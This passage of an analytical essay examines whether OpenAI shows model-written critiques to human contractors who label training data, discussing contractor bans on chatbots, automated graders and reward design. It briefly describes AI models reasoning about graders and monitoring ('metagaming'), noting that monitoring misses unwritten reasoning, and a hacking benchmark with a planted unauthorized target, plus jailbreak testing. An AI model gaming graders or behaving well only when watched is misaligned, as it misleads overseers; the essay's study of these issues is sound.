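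Three contractors told Cox that reviewers get this instruction, and two said that people had lost their work for using AI. One of them called this the surest way to be removed quickly. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that supplies such workers to AI developers. Mercor told Cox that its contracts "strictly prohibit the use of LLMs to complete projects".

These rules are about tools that workers bring themselves. A contractor who pastes ChatGPT's answer into another chatbot and submits the result has replaced the judgment that OpenAI is paying for. OpenAI wouldn't know which model had written the critique or whether the contractor had read it. With a critic built into the rating form, OpenAI would choose the model and could record every comment that the contractor kept, deleted or changed. OpenAI could therefore forbid outside chatbots and still make a built-in critic a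 standard part of labeling.

The ban is still slight evidence against built-in critics in that project. It forbids using AI for activities close to those CriticGPT was meant to help with. If the form had included model-written comments, the instructions would probably have needed an exception for them, and the passages Cox quotes contain none. But those passages are for people who review other contractors, whereas OpenAI's 2024 plan was for the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. Ten thousand people can also be working on very different tasks, and a project on code may have different rules from one on sycophancy.

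### Unrecorded help and deliberate errors

The firings suggest that some labels already reflect model-written critiques that OpenAI didn't intend. One contractor told Cox that they saw people using AI "all the time" and that many people in a group of thousands had been caught. Cox gives no rate, and "many" could still be a small share, since a hundred people would be 1% of a project of ten thousand. But those caught may be a small part of those who do it.

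A contractor's undeclared use of a chatbot has the risks of an official critic without the controls. McAleese and colleagues could compare critiques of different lengths and count how often contractors deleted a comment, but nobody can do that when the chatbot is undeclared. If many contractors use the same popular chatbot, they will also tend to make the same mistakes, just as contractors who start from the same draft may.

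Reviewers have few good ways to find labels made with a chatbot's help. Their instructions forbid AI-detection software as unreliable and tell them to judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work. Cox lists repetitive wording, certain punctuation habits and very fast completion among the signs. A careful contractor who rewrites a chatbot's critique, or who uses it only to choose a score, would show few of these signs.

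Another contractor, who had trained models for several AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. Showing a critique wouldn't help with someone who doesn't intend to judge correctly. But a critic could run in the background and send any label that conflicts with its critique to a second contractor. For example, if the first contractor preferred the faulty "/safedir" function and the critic flagged that it opens files outside the directory, the second contractor would review that choice.

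The 2024 audit worked much like this, and OpenAI could have continued the practice without showing critiques to most of its contractors. Interviews with raters might then never reveal it.

### Other developers

OpenAI shares some of its labor supply with its rivals. Mercor's customers also include Anthropic and Meta, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Mercor described its ban on language models as a general term of its contracts, so the ban may well apply to work for these companies too. We can't tell from the ban, or from the OpenAI rules, what a customer's own rating form contains.

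Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it uses human review to improve its models, but that leaves open whether the reviewers see critiques. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, Google DeepMind tested how model-written evidence, reasoning and verdicts affect paid raters. The experiments measured results against an answer key, and in that respect they go further than anything OpenAI has published since 2024. They don't establish that Google labels its training data this way.

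Mercor confirmed a security breach in April 2026, and the hacking group Lapsus$ published samples of what it claimed was stolen data. Nolan, citing TechCrunch, mentions two videos that purportedly show Mercor's AI systems in conversation with contractors. Even if the videos are genuine, the conversations could just as easily be job interviews as help with ratings. The videos also involve Mercor's systems, so they aren't evidence of an OpenAI critic.

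### Grading without a contractor

In the 2024 plan, a person still made the final judgment, whereas an automated grader makes that judgment without a person. Trębacz and colleagues describe using such graders in their account of how OpenAI trains models to write code, where they say automated checks reduce errors "at scale". They distinguish these checks, which they also call reward models, from the reviewer that engineers use.

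During training, OpenAI wants to catch as many potential mistakes as possible and accepts that the checks will be over-sensitive, but for the engineers' reviewer it put precision first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 programs are buggy. A sensitive checker flags 90 of the buggy programs and 270 of the 900 sound ones, while a cautious checker flags 50 buggy programs and 45 sound ones. In training, a program earns a reward of 1 if the checker doesn't flag it and 0 if it does.

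| | Sensitive checker | Cautious checker |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy programs flagged | 90 | 50 |
| Sound programs flagged | 270 | 45 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 25% | 53% |
| Average reward for a sound program | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Average reward for a buggy program | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| **Advantage of writing sound code** | **0.60** | **0.45** |

An engineer would soon ignore the sensitive checker, because three in four of its warnings are false. But it is better for training than the other checker, because it gives sound code a larger advantage on average and nobody has to read the 270 false alarms. This agrees with experiments by Egashira and colleagues, in which wrongly rejecting correct answers did less damage than consistently approving wrong ones.

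The calculation assumes that false alarms are spread evenly over correct programs, but they may follow a pattern that shapes how the model writes. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model that optimizes too hard for the reward may become overly cautious or stylized, which can frustrate users. They therefore train the reviewer separately, though they also monitor how well it grades Codex's own code.

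A critic shown to contractors would fall between these two cases. Its output trains a model, so missed bugs are a serious problem, as in automated checking. But a person has to read each comment, so false alarms take up time and can mislead, as they do for an engineer. Settings chosen for either of the other systems may therefore not suit labeling.

### How a critique becomes a score

An automated grader can use critiques without showing them to anyone. CriticGPT's reward model read a critique and returned a number directly. In a critique-then-score design, the grader first writes out what is wrong with an answer and then bases its score on that text. Applied to the "/safedir" task, it would work like this:

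1. The model in training writes several versions of the function.
2. The grader receives the user's request, one of the versions, and any extra information the developer has about the task, such as a list of paths that the function must refuse.
3. The grader writes a critique. It might note that the function opens "/safedir_private/salaries.txt", which is on the list.
4. The grader reads its own critique and gives the function a low score.
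5. The training algorithm makes high-scoring versions more likely.

Writing the critique first lets the grader work through the code before it gives a score. Developers can also read the critique if the scores look odd. But a false claim in the critique at step 3 can lower the score at step 4, since no contractor is there to delete it. Trębacz and colleagues don't specify whether OpenAI's checks generate critiques before scores.

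In a Google DeepMind experiment published in 2026, Kenton and colleagues split these steps between two models, a critic and a weaker judge. The critiques made the training more effective even though no person read them.

Trębacz and colleagues write that training-time checks can use extra information about the task, which removes the need to guess what the developer wanted. The Astra card describes a grader that OpenAI gave this kind of information during testing. In a difficult hacking benchmark, OpenAI had planted a tempting target that the model was not authorized to attack. GPT-5.4 Thinking read the model's reasoning and judged whether its good behavior depended on having noticed the oversight. OpenAI told this grader which service was the trap, and that knowing about a test did not by itself count as knowing about the trap. A contractor or engineer reading the same record without this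 information would have to work it out.

Automated graders also make mistakes. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and used graders to decide whether the replies broke its policies. GPT-5.2 Instant scored lower than its predecessor, but OpenAI traced some of the model's apparent errors to the graders. Grader mistakes like these, which made the model look worse in a test, would change the reward if they happened in training.

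Scoring against a written checklist can also favor long answers, because each added sentence is another chance to meet a criterion. OpenAI corrects for this on HealthBench Professional, a test of models' answers for clinicians, by subtracting 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the correction lowers its score from 68.2 to 64.7. CriticGPT's search instead added a bonus for length.

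A model may also learn to think about the grader instead of the task. OpenAI calls this metagaming and measures it by looking for reasoning about grading, rewards or monitoring in what the model writes while it works. The measure misses any such reasoning that the model doesn't write down. OpenAI reports that metagaming increased slightly during Astra's training, though the change varied by dataset. Reasoning about a grader is an early sign of the problem that Filan raised about critics, but it doesn't prove that the model is exploiting the grader.

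People still contribute to this kind of training, but some of them do different work. In *OpenAI’s Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers*, Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information described an expert whose job was to write linguistics problems that OpenAI's models couldn't solve. He managed three or four a week against o3, but only one or two against GPT-5. Someone in this role needs help finding a model's weaknesses more than help rating its answers. His experience doesn't show how common such work is, and the 404 Media reports show that ordinary rating continues.

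### Disuse or nondisclosure

The record supports two readings. The first is that OpenAI did not make critics a regular part of contractors' work. The December 2025 statement fits this reading best, at least for CriticGPT. The ban on reviewers using AI also fits, and the automated checks gave OpenAI another way to use a model's judgment in training.

On the second reading, OpenAI shows critiques to contractors or uses them to select labels for rechecking, but hasn't described the practice publicly. The training disclosures are consistent with this because they contain little about labeling of any kind. The contractors who spoke to Cox weren't allowed to talk to the press, so details of the rating form would rarely become public through them.

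The lack of any mention of critics in the training disclosures is only weak evidence that OpenAI doesn't use them in labeling. A rough calculation can start from a 50 percent chance that it does. If OpenAI uses critics, there is perhaps a 90 percent chance that these short sections would leave them out. If it doesn't, the sections certainly won't mention any. The probability of use after reading them is then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.50), or about 47 percent.

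The December 2025 statement deserves more weight than that because it comes directly from someone who worked on CriticGPT. It makes lasting use of the 2024 model unlikely, though not impossible if the authors meant only code review. It has much less bearing on later critics. When OpenAI found CriticGPT unsuitable in 2025, it had already built a reviewer that could run code and search a whole project, and the statement doesn't rule out OpenAI giving contractors something similar.

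OpenAI's use of critics may also differ between projects. It could give a critic to contractors who rate code, forbid contractors who judge sycophancy from using any AI, and use automated graders where tests can show whether an answer is correct. Each document or interview would then accurately describe only part of the work and be misleading if applied to the rest.
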